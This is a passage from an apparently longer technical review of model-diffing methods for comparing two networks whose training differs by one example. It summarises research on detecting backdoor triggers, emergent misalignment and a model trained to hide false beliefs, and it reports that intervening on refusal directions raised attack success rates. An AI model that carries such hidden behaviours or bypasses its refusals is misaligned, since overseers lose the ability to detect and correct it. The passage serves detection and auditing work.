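Zhu and colleagues confirmed the contrast with their stricter test but found less sparsity in recent models. RL left 36–92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that training entirely in 32-bit numbers eliminates the sparsity. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found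 the sparsity weak in 32-bit numbers and strongest in an 8-bit format.

Rounding therefore explains why so many differences are exactly zero, but not why some weights move more than others. Almost every weight gets some gradient, but the gradients vary widely in size. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) proves that a weight's average gradient is at most the square root of its Fisher information times a factor that depends on the training method. In a small language model, the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher information included 47.4% of the weights with the largest gradients, compared with 1% for a random choice.

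This unevenness can make unrelated training runs look alike. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model twice with different seeds and found that 60.5% of the weights changed in one run had also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues found more overlap than expected by chance even among five RL runs with different datasets. The overlap disappeared when they rotated the weights without changing the network's function, so it depended on how the pretrained network's weights were arranged.

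None of these experiments changed just one example, but they suggest two precautions for a twin study. The researcher should save the 32-bit weights, since rounding them could make a diffuse effect look confined to a few positions. If repeated pairs change the same positions, the researcher should compare that overlap with the overlap between control pairs, because the overlap expected by random chance is too low a baseline.

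### The angle between repeated differences

Repeating the twin experiment shows whether the example pushes the weights in a consistent direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(δ, δ′) = δ·δ′ / (‖δ‖‖δ′‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96.

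All the repeated pairs should start from the same checkpoint, but each pair should use a different data order, shared by both twins. The cosine should then compare the difference between the twins in one pair with the difference between the twins in another. Comparing the twins' movements away from the checkpoint instead could give a high cosine whatever the changed example did, because those movements also include what the twins learned from the other examples.

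A real effect can still produce a low cosine. Suppose each difference is the sum of a consistent part of length 1 and a random part of length 3. If the random parts are perpendicular to each other and to the consistent part, two differences have a cosine of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Averaging nine differences reduces the random part to length 1, so two such averages have a cosine of about 0.5.

The cosine between two weight differences should be compared with the cosines between differences from random-replacement pairs, because training favours some directions over others. Two unrelated random vectors with a million entries typically have a cosine of about 0.001 in size, so using them as the baseline can exaggerate the significance of a cosine of 0.1. For low-rank adapters, the comparison should use the product BA, since different matrices B and A can give the same product.

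Two training runs can also change the same weights in unrelated directions. For example, the updates (1, 1) and (1, −1) change the same two weights, but their cosine similarity is 0. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that RL models' updates in the same layer were almost perpendicular, while supervised fine-tuning tended to produce updates along shared directions. This is compatible with the overlap that Mukherjee and colleagues found, because they measured only which weights changed.

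### The structure of a layer's difference

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a layer's difference into simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction in the layer's input, each u is a direction in its output, and the singular value σ is the strength of the connection between them. The u's are perpendicular to one another, as are the v's, and each has length 1. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

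Take u = (0.6, 0.8), v = (0.8, 0.6) and σ = 0.5. The difference σuvᵀ is

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Output 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

All four weights have changed, but the difference has rank one. It changes the output by (0.3, 0.4), which is 0.5 in the direction of u, for the input (0.8, 0.6), and does not change the output for the perpendicular input (−0.6, 0.8). Sparsity and low rank are separate properties, so a difference that changes fewer weights can have a higher rank. For example, a difference that added 0.35 to each diagonal entry would change only two weights and have about the same length, but its rank would be two.

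Counting nonzero singular values is unreliable in practice because tiny errors can raise the rank. Changing the top-left entry from 0.24 to 0.241 makes the rank two, although the new singular value is only about a thousandth of the old one. A better summary is the share of the squared length in the largest pieces, which is σ₁²/Σσᵢ² for the first piece. Mukherjee and colleagues report ranks above 99% of the maximum for RL updates, but these figures don't show how evenly the singular values were spread.

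### Why one token gives a rank-one change

A low rank is natural at the moment when twins first separate. A linear layer turns an input a into an output y = Wa. Let e be the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of y. The weight Wᵢⱼ affects the loss only by multiplying aⱼ and adding the result to yᵢ, so its derivative is eᵢaⱼ. The whole gradient is the matrix eaᵀ, and a step of plain gradient descent changes the weights by

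ΔW = −η·eaᵀ.

This update has rank one, whatever the layer's size. With a = (0.8, 0.6), e = (−0.6, −0.8) and η = 0.5, the step produces exactly the matrix above. The input direction comes from the token's activations, and the output direction comes from how changing the layer's output would reduce the loss.

The same holds for the first difference between twins if one is trained on a token that the other is not. If one token replaces another, the difference has two such terms and its rank can be two. A text of T tokens gives a sum of up to T terms. Even the loss on one target word can involve several positions in the lower layers of a language model, because attention passes information between them.

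Later steps obscure this structure further. The twins' gradients now differ slightly on every other example too, and each example adds terms with its own input and output directions. A single changed token can therefore lead to a weight difference of high rank, even if it never appears in training again.

Adaptive optimisers such as Adam can raise the rank in a single step, because they divide each entry of the gradient by a running measure of how large that entry has been. Suppose the gradient is proportional to the matrix above, and past gradients were twice as large in the top right corner as elsewhere. Dividing that entry by 2 turns 0.18 into 0.09 and gives the matrix rank two, with a second singular value about 13% as large as the first.

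*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how the optimiser affects the rank of weight updates in RL. In mathematics training on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, updates from AdamW, a common version of Adam, had about 88% of the maximum rank, while updates from plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) had 24–26%. Adding momentum to SGD made almost no difference, and another adaptive optimiser without momentum also gave high ranks, which suggests that adaptive step sizes are the cause.

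However, SGD also left at least 99.94% of the weights unchanged in these runs, which alone limits the rank. If 0.01% of the entries in a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns change, about 1,678 entries are nonzero, so the rank cannot exceed 41% of the maximum. The low rank may partly reflect how few changes survived rounding. Researchers could test this more cleanly by training a twin pair with plain gradient descent in 32-bit numbers and computing an SVD right after the changed example first appears.

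Low-rank adapters need separate treatment because they limit the rank of the weight change by design. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) applied SVD to the complete weight matrices before and after fine-tuning, rather than to their difference. Adapters left "intruder dimensions", strong singular directions unlike any in the pretrained matrix, while full fine-tuning did not. These directions grew during training. With an adapter of rank 2,048, the one model tested on mathematics had none and closely resembled a fully fine-tuned model. A prominent new direction in adapter-trained twins may therefore come from the adapter rather than from anything unusual about the example.

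### Reading a behaviour from the difference

Several methods are designed to infer what a network has learned by examining its weights. The tests described here all involved fine-tuning on many examples or editing a model directly, rather than comparing two networks trained identically except for one example.

**Singular directions as detectors.** In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) compared fine-tuned language models with their original versions. For two weight matrices in each layer, they computed the difference between the versions and took its 20 strongest output directions. They recorded the range of cosine similarities between each direction and the model's activations on ordinary conversations, then flagged any text that produced a similarity outside that range.

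They tested this on models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret phrase switches on. In eight of nine set-ups, the method flagged at least 93% of the responses to prompts containing the phrase, with a false alarm rate below 1%. In the ninth it flagged 66.7%, which they attribute to the trigger words being common in the ordinary conversations. On models trained to forget certain subjects, it detected between 36% and 95% of responses about those subjects.

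The same directions revealed that Qwen 2.5 had learned to use emojis, and a separate test confirmed that it used them more than two comparable models did. But the strongest directions can miss part of the training data. In another model, OLMo, political content made up about 2–4% of the fine-tuning data, but none of the model's directions received a political label. One example in a large fine-tuning set would be much harder to find. Applying SVD to the difference between twins should help, since subtraction removes much of what both learned from the rest of the data.

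**Contrastive weight vectors.** To look for a known trait, a researcher can fine-tune one copy of a model on answers that show the trait and another on answers that show its opposite. Subtracting the second copy's weights from the first's gives a vector for the trait. If the change in another model's weights during fine-tuning has a high cosine similarity with this vector, the training may have moved that model towards the trait. For emergent misalignment, such vectors have mostly distinguished harmful training sets from harmless ones, without requiring a prompt that elicits bad behaviour. A twin pair gives the same kind of contrast, but from one example rather than two opposing datasets.

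**Diff Interpretation Tuning.** In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it was changed. They created 4,660 models, each of which would refer to a particular topic only after a secret code, then trained one adapter to make all of them name their topics. They tested the adapter on 100 new models, and another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. For Qwen3-4B, the average score was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

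A second adapter was trained to summarise the news that a model had been fine-tuned on. Each model's fine-tuning data was 100 stories with the same underlying headline, and the adapter scored 4.22 for recovering that headline. Neither adapter worked on the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on news, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics. An adapter trained to report the secret codes got none of 100 right for any of the five models tested. Using this method for single examples would probably require training an adapter on thousands of twin pairs with known changes. Goel and colleagues' results give little reason to expect it to recognise a kind of change missing from those pairs.

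**Parameter decomposition** splits a network's weight matrices into many rank-one components, chosen so that as few as possible matter for any given input. Unlike SVD, it uses the network's behaviour to decide how to split the weights. A researcher can label each component by the inputs that activate it, then describe a change to the network by which components became stronger or weaker. In 2026, researchers adjusted the strength of one component in a language model with 67 million weights, which reduced the model's ability to predict German to chance. Its predictions of English, French and Spanish were largely unaffected, but its predictions of Italian got worse, and the component turned out to respond to some Italian text too. The adjustment needed only about four German tokens, although finding and labelling the component had required much more text. The researchers edited one model, so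 their results don't show whether a component can describe the difference between twins.

**Selecting likely training data.** In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025), Morris, Yin and colleagues used gradients to search a large public text collection for data that could explain the change between an original and a fine-tuned model. In the simplest case, a single training step from a shared checkpoint, the weight difference is a sum of the training examples' gradients, so a candidate whose gradient points in a similar direction could have helped produce it.

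On a news classification task, training on the selected data gave 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly selected data and 88% for the expert benchmark. On web documents, the selected data reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for an expert model. The method therefore finds useful substitutes for the training data, even when the collection contains none of the original examples. Identifying or reconstructing one particular example from the weights is harder.

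### Testing whether a difference causes a behaviour

Distances, counts, angles and singular values describe a weight difference. To show that part of it causes a behaviour, a researcher has to change that part and see whether the behaviour changes.

One option is to retrain the network while updating only selected weights. Mukherjee and colleagues did this with the weights that had changed during RL. The restricted models performed as well as the fully trained ones or better, and over 90% of the weights ended within 0.00001 of their fully trained values. But selecting those weights required the results of the first run. Zhang and colleagues instead chose the weights with the highest Fisher information before training. Training only 0.1% of the weights, chosen this way, recovered 85% of the usual improvement in mathematics, far more than training a random selection of the same size. These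 weights were enough to learn the task, but Zhang and colleagues point out that other selections might work too.

For a twin pair, the same test would retrain the changed twin while keeping all but the selected weights identical to the other twin's. If the retrained twin again responds to an inserted marker, the selected weights are enough to produce the effect. Random selections of the same size are an essential control, because the network may be able to store the example almost anywhere.

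Researchers can also intervene while the network runs. Zhong and Raghunathan removed the component of the activations along selected directions. In a model trained to forget hazardous biology, this restored 77% of the original performance on biology questions. In a model trained to block harmful requests, intervening along such a direction and adding a short prompt prefix raised the success rate of attacks from 9.6% to 82.1%. The directions therefore affected the models' behaviour and were not just correlated with it.

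However, removing a direction from the activations also removes whatever the original network put there. Suppose the original layer passes its input through unchanged, and fine-tuning adds the rank-one difference from the 2-by-2 example. The input (−0.6, 0.8) gives the same output before and after fine-tuning, but removing the component along u = (0.6, 0.8) changes that output to about (−0.77, 0.58). Subtracting σuvᵀ from the fine-tuned weights undoes only the change, so it is a better test of what that part of the difference does.

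## Comparing activations, features and outputs

The simplest way to find out what a weight difference does is to run both networks on the same inputs and subtract their activations. If a layer produces the list of values y in the original network and y′ in its twin, at the same token of the same text, the activation difference is y′ − y. A researcher can compute this at every layer and token, then average it over many texts. As with weights, subtracting makes sense only if each neuron has the same role in both networks.

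A single training step gives some idea of what to expect. If only one twin trains on a token with input a, a layer's weights first differ by the rank-one matrix −η·eaᵀ, where e is again the gradient at the layer's output. On another token, with input b, the layer's output then differs by

y′ − y = −η·(a·b)·e.

The difference has the same direction on every token (or the exact opposite, if a·b is negative), and its size depends on how much b overlaps with a. In the earlier rank-one example, where a was (0.8, 0.6), the output for the input (1, 0) changes by (0.24, 0.32), which is 80% of the change on the trained token. A changed example can therefore affect the layer's output on unrelated text if that text produces overlapping activations. The calculation covers one layer and one training step, and later layers and later training alter the result.

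Averaging the differences can hide changes. If a neuron's value rises by 2 on half of the texts and falls by 2 on the other half, the average difference is zero. A difference of 10 on one token in 10,000 adds only 0.001 to the average. It helps to also record the average magnitude of the differences and to read the texts where they are largest.

### Reading the average difference

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how much the average can reveal after narrow fine-tuning, on a small dataset about one subject or behaviour. They compared 33 fine-tuned language models with the versions from before that fine-tuning:

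- 20 models had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example about baking cakes.
- Six had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice on extreme sports, and showed emergent misalignment.
- Six had learned a game in which they hint at a secret word.
- One had picked up a love of cats from sequences of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning.

The models came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and had between 1 and 32 billion weights. Minder and colleagues ran each pair on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They took the middle layer's activations at only the first five tokens and averaged the differences separately at each position.

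They turned these average differences into words in two ways. The logit lens applies the final layer's operations to the difference, as if it were the network's last activation, and gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Patchscope uses a prompt that repeats a pattern of a word, an arrow and the same word again. It inserts the difference, suitably scaled, at the end of the prompt, and the network continues the pattern with the word that best fits the inserted values. The top results included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for the cat-loving model, and "stocks" and "investments" for the model trained on financial advice.

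Another language model, given the true training objective, rated 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens as relevant at the best position in each case. Minder and colleagues also added the scaled difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text, a technique called steering. The resulting text resembled the fine-tuning data. When they asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its response mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

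To test whether these results would help someone who didn't know the answer, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent had to work out what each model had learned, and in some runs it could send a limited number of prompts to both models. A grader scored its answer from 1 to 5. A score of 2 usually meant the agent had found the broad subject, and 4 or more required specific details.

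| What the agent had | Models with a score of at least 2 | Models with a score of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation results only | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The gain on the broad subject is more than twofold. The gain on details is about thirtyfold, but the exact ratio means little because it comes from dividing by 1%. The activation results helped least with the word game, because those models' outputs already made it clear that they had learned it.

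### Why the trace is so clear

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every document in a narrow dataset shares a theme, so the network can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards that theme whatever the text. They tested this by replacing the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's value. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models tested, so the shift had been helping there. On ordinary text, the loss fell for the Qwen and Llama models, so the shift had been doing harm. For the Gemma model it rose slightly, but about as much as when they replaced randomly chosen components.

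Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removes most of the trace. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added up to 80,000 unrelated ones. Even 4,000 weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent no longer scored above 2 on average for any model, and with twice as much unrelated text, steering had almost no effect on how closely the output resembled the fine-tuning data. A small Llama model lost its trace with the smallest amount of unrelated text, but it also learned the false facts less firmly. In one Qwen model, some relevant tokens always remained. Training on fewer false-fact documents also weakened both the trace and the learning of the false facts.

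Chat training, which uses varied conversations, left little or no trace. A single changed example in a varied dataset seems just as unlikely to leave one. A constant shift towards the example's theme would help on that example but hurt on all the others, so training is unlikely to produce one. Subtracting one twin from the other removes what both learned from the rest of the data, but it won't reveal a constant shift if training didn't produce one. The text of the changed example and close variations of it are better inputs for the comparison than random web pages.

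### Centred kernel alignment

When neurons no longer correspond, a researcher can compare how the two networks arrange a set of inputs. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this with similarity tables like those in Theiss and colleagues' study. Let Y be a matrix with one row of activations for each input, after subtracting each neuron's average over the inputs, and let Y′ be the same for the twin. The table K = YYᵀ records how similar each pair of inputs looks to the original, and K′ = Y′Y′ᵀ does so for the twin. In its linear form,

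CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ / (√(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ²) · √(Σᵢⱼ K′ᵢⱼ²)).

CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. It is 1 if they match up to a scale factor and 0 if they have nothing in common. Reordering the neurons, rotating the activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, places CKA in a line of research mainly on whether independently trained networks learn similar representations. Finding what one training change introduced is a different task, and a single overall score is poorly suited to it for three reasons.

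CKA sums over all inputs, so a change on a few of them hardly affects it. Suppose 1,000 inputs have activations of length 1, spread evenly over ten directions. If the twin differs on only one input, where it adds a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the original activation, CKA is still 0.999.

CKA can also miss changes in neurons whose activations vary little. Suppose a layer has two unrelated neurons, with variances of 100 and 1. In the twin, the first neuron is identical, but the second takes unrelated values with the same variance. CKA is still 0.9999, even though half of the neurons differ, because each neuron counts in proportion to its squared variance.

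Finally, centring removes any constant shift. If the twins' activations differ by the same vector on every input, CKA is exactly 1. CKA would therefore not reflect the average differences that Minder and colleagues decoded, to the extent that they are the same for all texts. This makes a high CKA weak evidence that a changed example had no effect. CKA is more useful for twins trained from random weights, where a low value is a sign that subtracting activations position by position may not mean much.

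### Sparse autoencoders

An average difference gives one direction for each position, even when training has changed several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate them. Such an autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

f = ReLU(Wₑy + b), ŷ = W_d·f + c

The encoder Wₑ turns the activations y into a longer list f of feature values, most of them zero. The decoder W_d then rebuilds an approximation ŷ, and each of its columns is the direction that belongs to one feature. In the classic version, training minimises

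‖y − ŷ‖² + λΣfᵢ,

where the first part rewards accuracy and the second, an L1 penalty, keeps most features at zero. The researcher records activations from the network on a large body of text and trains only the autoencoder, leaving the network as it was. Afterwards, the texts on which a feature is most active suggest what it represents. A feature that responds to recipes and oven temperatures, for example, probably has to do with baking.

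The simplest way to compare a fine-tuned network with the original is to train an autoencoder on the original, pass both networks' activations through it and look for features that are more active in one of them. But this autoencoder may have no feature for something that exists only in the fine-tuned network. It can be trained further on the fine-tuned network, but a new feature might then reflect the new text rather than the new weights. Barez and colleagues describe a method from 2024 that separates these causes by training the autoencoder in stages, first on the original network with the fine-tuning text, then on the fine-tuned network with the old text, and finally on the fine-tuned network with the fine-tuning text. A feature that appears only in the last stage is a better candidate for something that fine-tuning introduced.

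### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both networks at once. In the version described by Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, training repeats these steps:

1. Run both networks on the same text and record their activations, y and y′, at the same layer and token.
2. Encode each with its own matrix and average the results: u = ½(Wₑy + Wₑ′y′).
3. Keep only the largest values in u across a batch of tokens and set the rest to zero, an operation called BatchTopK. The result is a single list of feature values, f, for both networks.
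4. Rebuild each network's activations with its own decoder: ŷ = W_d·f and ŷ′ = W_d′·f.
5. Adjust all four matrices to reduce both reconstruction errors.

Every feature ends up with a direction dᵢ in the original and a direction dᵢ′ in the other network. If a feature is useless for rebuilding the original's activations, dᵢ should shrink towards zero. The usual measure compares the two lengths:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ′‖ / (‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖)

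An R near 0.5 suggests that the networks share the feature, an R near 1 suggests that it belongs to the fine-tuned network, and an R near 0 suggests that it belongs to the original. For example, lengths of 0.1 and 0.9 give an R of 0.9.

### Features that only look new

The L1 penalty that early crosscoders used instead of BatchTopK produced false discoveries in two ways. One was by shrinking a weak direction to zero. Suppose both networks represent a concept, with strength 0.15 in the original and 1 in the fine-tuned network. If the feature value is fixed at 1, training sets each direction's length w to minimise (strength − w)² + λw. The best length is the strength minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the lengths are 0 and 0.8, so R is exactly 1 and the concept looks entirely new, even though the original network also represents it.

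The penalty can also split one concept into two features. If the concept has strength 1 in both networks, a shared feature with lengths 1 and 1 has a penalty of 2λ. Separate features for the original and fine-tuned networks have the same total penalty, so it doesn't favour the shared feature, which is the correct description. BatchTopK does, because it limits the number of active features, and the shared feature counts as one while the separate features count as two.

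The problem showed up on a large scale when researchers compared the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 with its chat-trained counterpart. Thousands of features in an L1 crosscoder appeared to exist only in the chat model. The researchers then fitted how much each feature contributed to each network's activations, and found most of these features in both. With BatchTopK, the false ones disappeared, and the remaining chat-only features were easier to interpret. Some responded to requests that the model would refuse.

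Even with BatchTopK, a feature that appears exclusive to one network may not be new. Barez and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and that current dictionary methods cannot tell a rotated feature from a new one. They recommend treating every apparently exclusive feature as a hypothesis. Crosscoders also favour shared features, because a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error in both networks, while an exclusive feature of the same strength reduces it in only one. A crosscoder may therefore never learn a feature that is both rare and exclusive.

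One way around this is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the differences y′ − y, which leave out whatever the networks share. On the same Gemma pair, the researchers added each method's reconstructed difference to the original's activations and ran the result through the later layers of the chat model. The crosscoder's reconstruction closed 60% of the gap to the chat model's real outputs, but the part of the difference it failed to reconstruct also closed 60%. For the autoencoder trained on differences, the reconstruction closed 88% and the unreconstructed part 30%. Chat training is a very large change, however. In a twin pair, much of the difference may be training noise, and the autoencoder would learn features from that noise too. Training a second autoencoder on a control pair would show which kinds of feature appear anyway.

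### Delta-Crosscoder and its ten test models

Kassem and colleagues modify the crosscoder to favour small differences. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and leave the rest for features that may differ. They also add a loss term that penalises errors in predicting y′ − y from the unreserved features alone. To make differences more frequent in the training text, they have each model answer 100,000 general prompts and then run both models on all the answers.

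They tested this on ten fine-tuned models with about 8 or 9 billion weights each: two with false facts, one that played the word game, one with the love of cats, and six with emergent misalignment. For each model, they took the three features with the highest R, steered with them and read the texts that activated them most. They counted a model as a success if at least one of these features made sense and steering with it changed behaviour in the expected way. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and a crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six. Plain BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five, depending on the setting. For one setting, the paper gives both numbers.

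In the cake model, one feature was most active on baking facts. When Kassem and colleagues added its direction to the original model, which had never seen the false documents, it agreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. In the misaligned models, they found one feature that raised or lowered harmful advice and another that controlled refusals. In the cat model, steering had weak and inconsistent effects unless the prompt asked about favourite animals.

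They also checked for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of a Llama model. All values of R stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature stood out. But identical copies produce identical activations, so this test includes no training noise. It is equivalent to the identical-pair control in a twin study. Nobody has shown what results the method gives for a perturbed pair.

A grader found Delta-Crosscoder's results about as informative as those from Minder and colleagues' method on false facts and emergent misalignment, equally informative on the word game, and less informative on the cat model. Kassem and colleagues consider their Delta-Crosscoder simpler to use because it needs no agent to question the models. However, it needs far more computation beforehand, since it trains on about 200 million tokens, while Minder and colleagues compute their averages from 50,000.

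The reserved sections of the dictionary come from earlier work on comparing models with different architectures. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a crosscoder with one section for shared features and a section for each model's own features. In all five runs, the crosscoder found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in a Qwen model. But a single comparison can flag thousands of features, and few of them may matter. The method's main advantage is that it works across different architectures, which isn't necessary for twins because they have the same one.

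### Swapping activations between the networks

Copying activations from one network into the other directly tests which ones affect its behavior. In a small exploratory experiment, a researcher took a Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice and overwrote the outputs of selected attention heads with the original model's values. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Overwriting 17 of the 784 heads raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 27 out of 36, close to the original's 30. A crosscoder trained on the same two models yielded no feature that clearly belonged to the fine-tuned one, and intervening on the closest candidate didn't help.

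The experiment also shows that multiple-choice scores can mislead. Adding the average activation difference to the original model almost erased its preference for safe options. But when the model wrote its own answers with the same vector added, 9 out of 15 were still safe, compared with 12 when a random vector of the same size was added. These results come from one seed, a language-model judge and fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter, but the reasons for checking written answers and including a random vector don't depend on those details.

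### Comparing next-token scores

At each token, a language model gives every entry in its vocabulary a score, or logit, which it converts into a probability. Comparing these scores can show changes too small to alter the text the model writes. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on ordinary text and subtracts one model's scores from the other's. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then counts how often each token appears across the lists. With 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts, there are 30,000 lists.

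When they repeated Minder and colleagues' mixing experiment, they added up to twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data. At every dose, this simple count found more relevant tokens than the activation method, and the agent scored higher with it. This is probably because fine-tuning can raise a relevant token from extremely improbable to very improbable, a change that is visible in the token scores but may be too weak a signal in an average activation.

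A variant separates several changes at once. It arranges the score increases in a table with a row for each context and a column for each token, then uses non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate the table with a few groups of tokens whose scores tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming words. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, from the headings in the training documents.

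Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Other researchers had given this model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, then trained it to hide them. (A reward model scores another model's answers during training.) The top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "Kotlin" matched a belief about that programming language, and "chocolate" matched a belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. Some matches are less convincing, since "math" and "Tech" are common enough to appear for other reasons. The choice of text also mattered, since a belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only with Spanish or multilingual text.

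This dependence on context would be a serious problem for a twin pair. If a changed example affects the scores in only one context out of 30,000, the token it promotes gets a count of 1 and does not reach the top of the list. The list will still fill up, because each context contributes the 100 or so tokens that rise most, whatever the reason. The changed example's own text, cut off just before the part that differs, is a better context to start with.

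### Amplifying the difference

Subtracted scores can also make a rare behaviour frequent enough to observe. The method in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) generates text from the scores

s′ + α·(s′ − s),

where s and s′ are the scores before and after training and α sets the strength. With only two possible tokens, this multiplies the odds after training by (odds after/odds before)^α. If training raised a token's odds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, then α = 1 raises them to 1 in 100. Small increases add up over a long answer, because every token in it comes from amplified scores.

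Goodfire's researchers tested this on mostly harmless data. They fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion weights on medical advice and varied the share of bad advice. With 5% bad advice, about 1 in 10,000 answers to an unrelated question about a troubled marriage was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30. In another model, trained with a hidden trigger phrase, the triggered behaviour already appeared occasionally without the phrase, and amplification made it a hundred times more common.

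They also used it to detect behaviour that would appear later in training. An OLMo model refused a certain harmful request in all of 50,000 attempts after 5% of a reinforcement-learning run, but complied about once in 100 attempts at the end of the run. When the change at the 5% mark was amplified with α = 20, the model complied once in 25 attempts, about four times the final rate. This illustrates the method's main limitation, which is that it can reveal that a behaviour is possible but overestimates how common it is. The text also becomes incoherent if α is too large.

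Of these studies, the 5% test comes closest to testing a small change in the data, but it compares the model before and after all of the fine-tuning. A twin comparison would use one model trained on the mixture and another trained on the same mixture without the bad advice. Amplification would then act on a more specific difference, but also on any noise that separates the two runs, so the same amplification would have to be applied to control pairs.

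### Comparing written answers

A researcher who has only the text written by two models can ask a third model what differs. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from pairs of models to 1,000 real user prompts. Their baseline used a language model to list the differences within each pair of answers, then grouped similar differences and summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "this model gives riskier advice". The alternative method passed all the answers through a separate reader model with a sparse autoencoder and looked for features that were active more often on one model's answers. They tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts, recording how often each behaviour appeared and how often it pointed to the right model.

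The two approaches performed about equally on both measures. The baseline tended to describe behaviour ("uses tables"), while the autoencoder listed symbols (more vertical bars and hyphens). For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, both detected the harmful advice, but only the baseline detected that answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. The hypothesis about harmful advice identified the right model every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of prompts.

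Neither approach found the main change in a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. The assumption never appeared in the answers to those prompts, so no method based on the answers could have found it. The result also isn't evidence against crosscoders or activation differences, since the autoencoder in this comparison processed only the finished text, not the activations of the models under study.

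### Choosing a method for a twin pair

None of these studies tested its method on two networks whose training data differed by a single example. The table lists what each method requires and the smallest change in training data in any reported test of it.

| Method | Access | Main cost | Smallest data change tested | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation difference | Activations | Running 10,000 short texts, then decoding | A narrow dataset, with and without unrelated text | Fades when the data are varied; opposite changes cancel |
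| CKA | Activations | Comparing every pair of inputs | No test on a small data change | Misses local changes and constant shifts |
| Autoencoder on differences | Activations | Training a dictionary | Chat training | Can build features from noise |
| BatchTopK crosscoder | Activations | Training a dictionary | A narrow dataset | Favours shared features; mistakes rotated features for new ones |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Activations and answers from both models | Training on 200 million tokens | A narrow dataset | Weak on the cat preference; no test with training noise |
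| Diff Mining | Next-token scores | Running 1,000 short texts | A narrow dataset mixed with twice as much unrelated text | Misses changes that the chosen text doesn't bring out |
| Amplification | Next-token scores | Running both models for every token generated | Fine-tuning data with 5% bad advice | Overstates frequency; incoherent at high strength |
| Language-model baseline | Written answers | Generating and comparing 1,000 pairs of answers | A narrow dataset | Misses anything that doesn't show in the answers |

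For one changed example, the measurements that need the least compute are also the most promising. A researcher can start by comparing the scores that both twins give to each token of the example, then subtract one twin's activations from the other's on the same tokens, layer by layer, to see where the difference first appears. Repeating this on reworded versions and on unrelated text shows how quickly the difference fades. If the example contains an inserted marker, the natural measurement is the scores for the answer that should follow the marker. Swapping activations between the twins at the layers where they differ most can then test whether those differences produce the change in the scores. A dictionary is worth training only if these steps reveal a difference on many texts, because an effect confined to a few tokens contributes almost nothing to the dictionary's loss.

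## Testing whether a difference comes from the changed example

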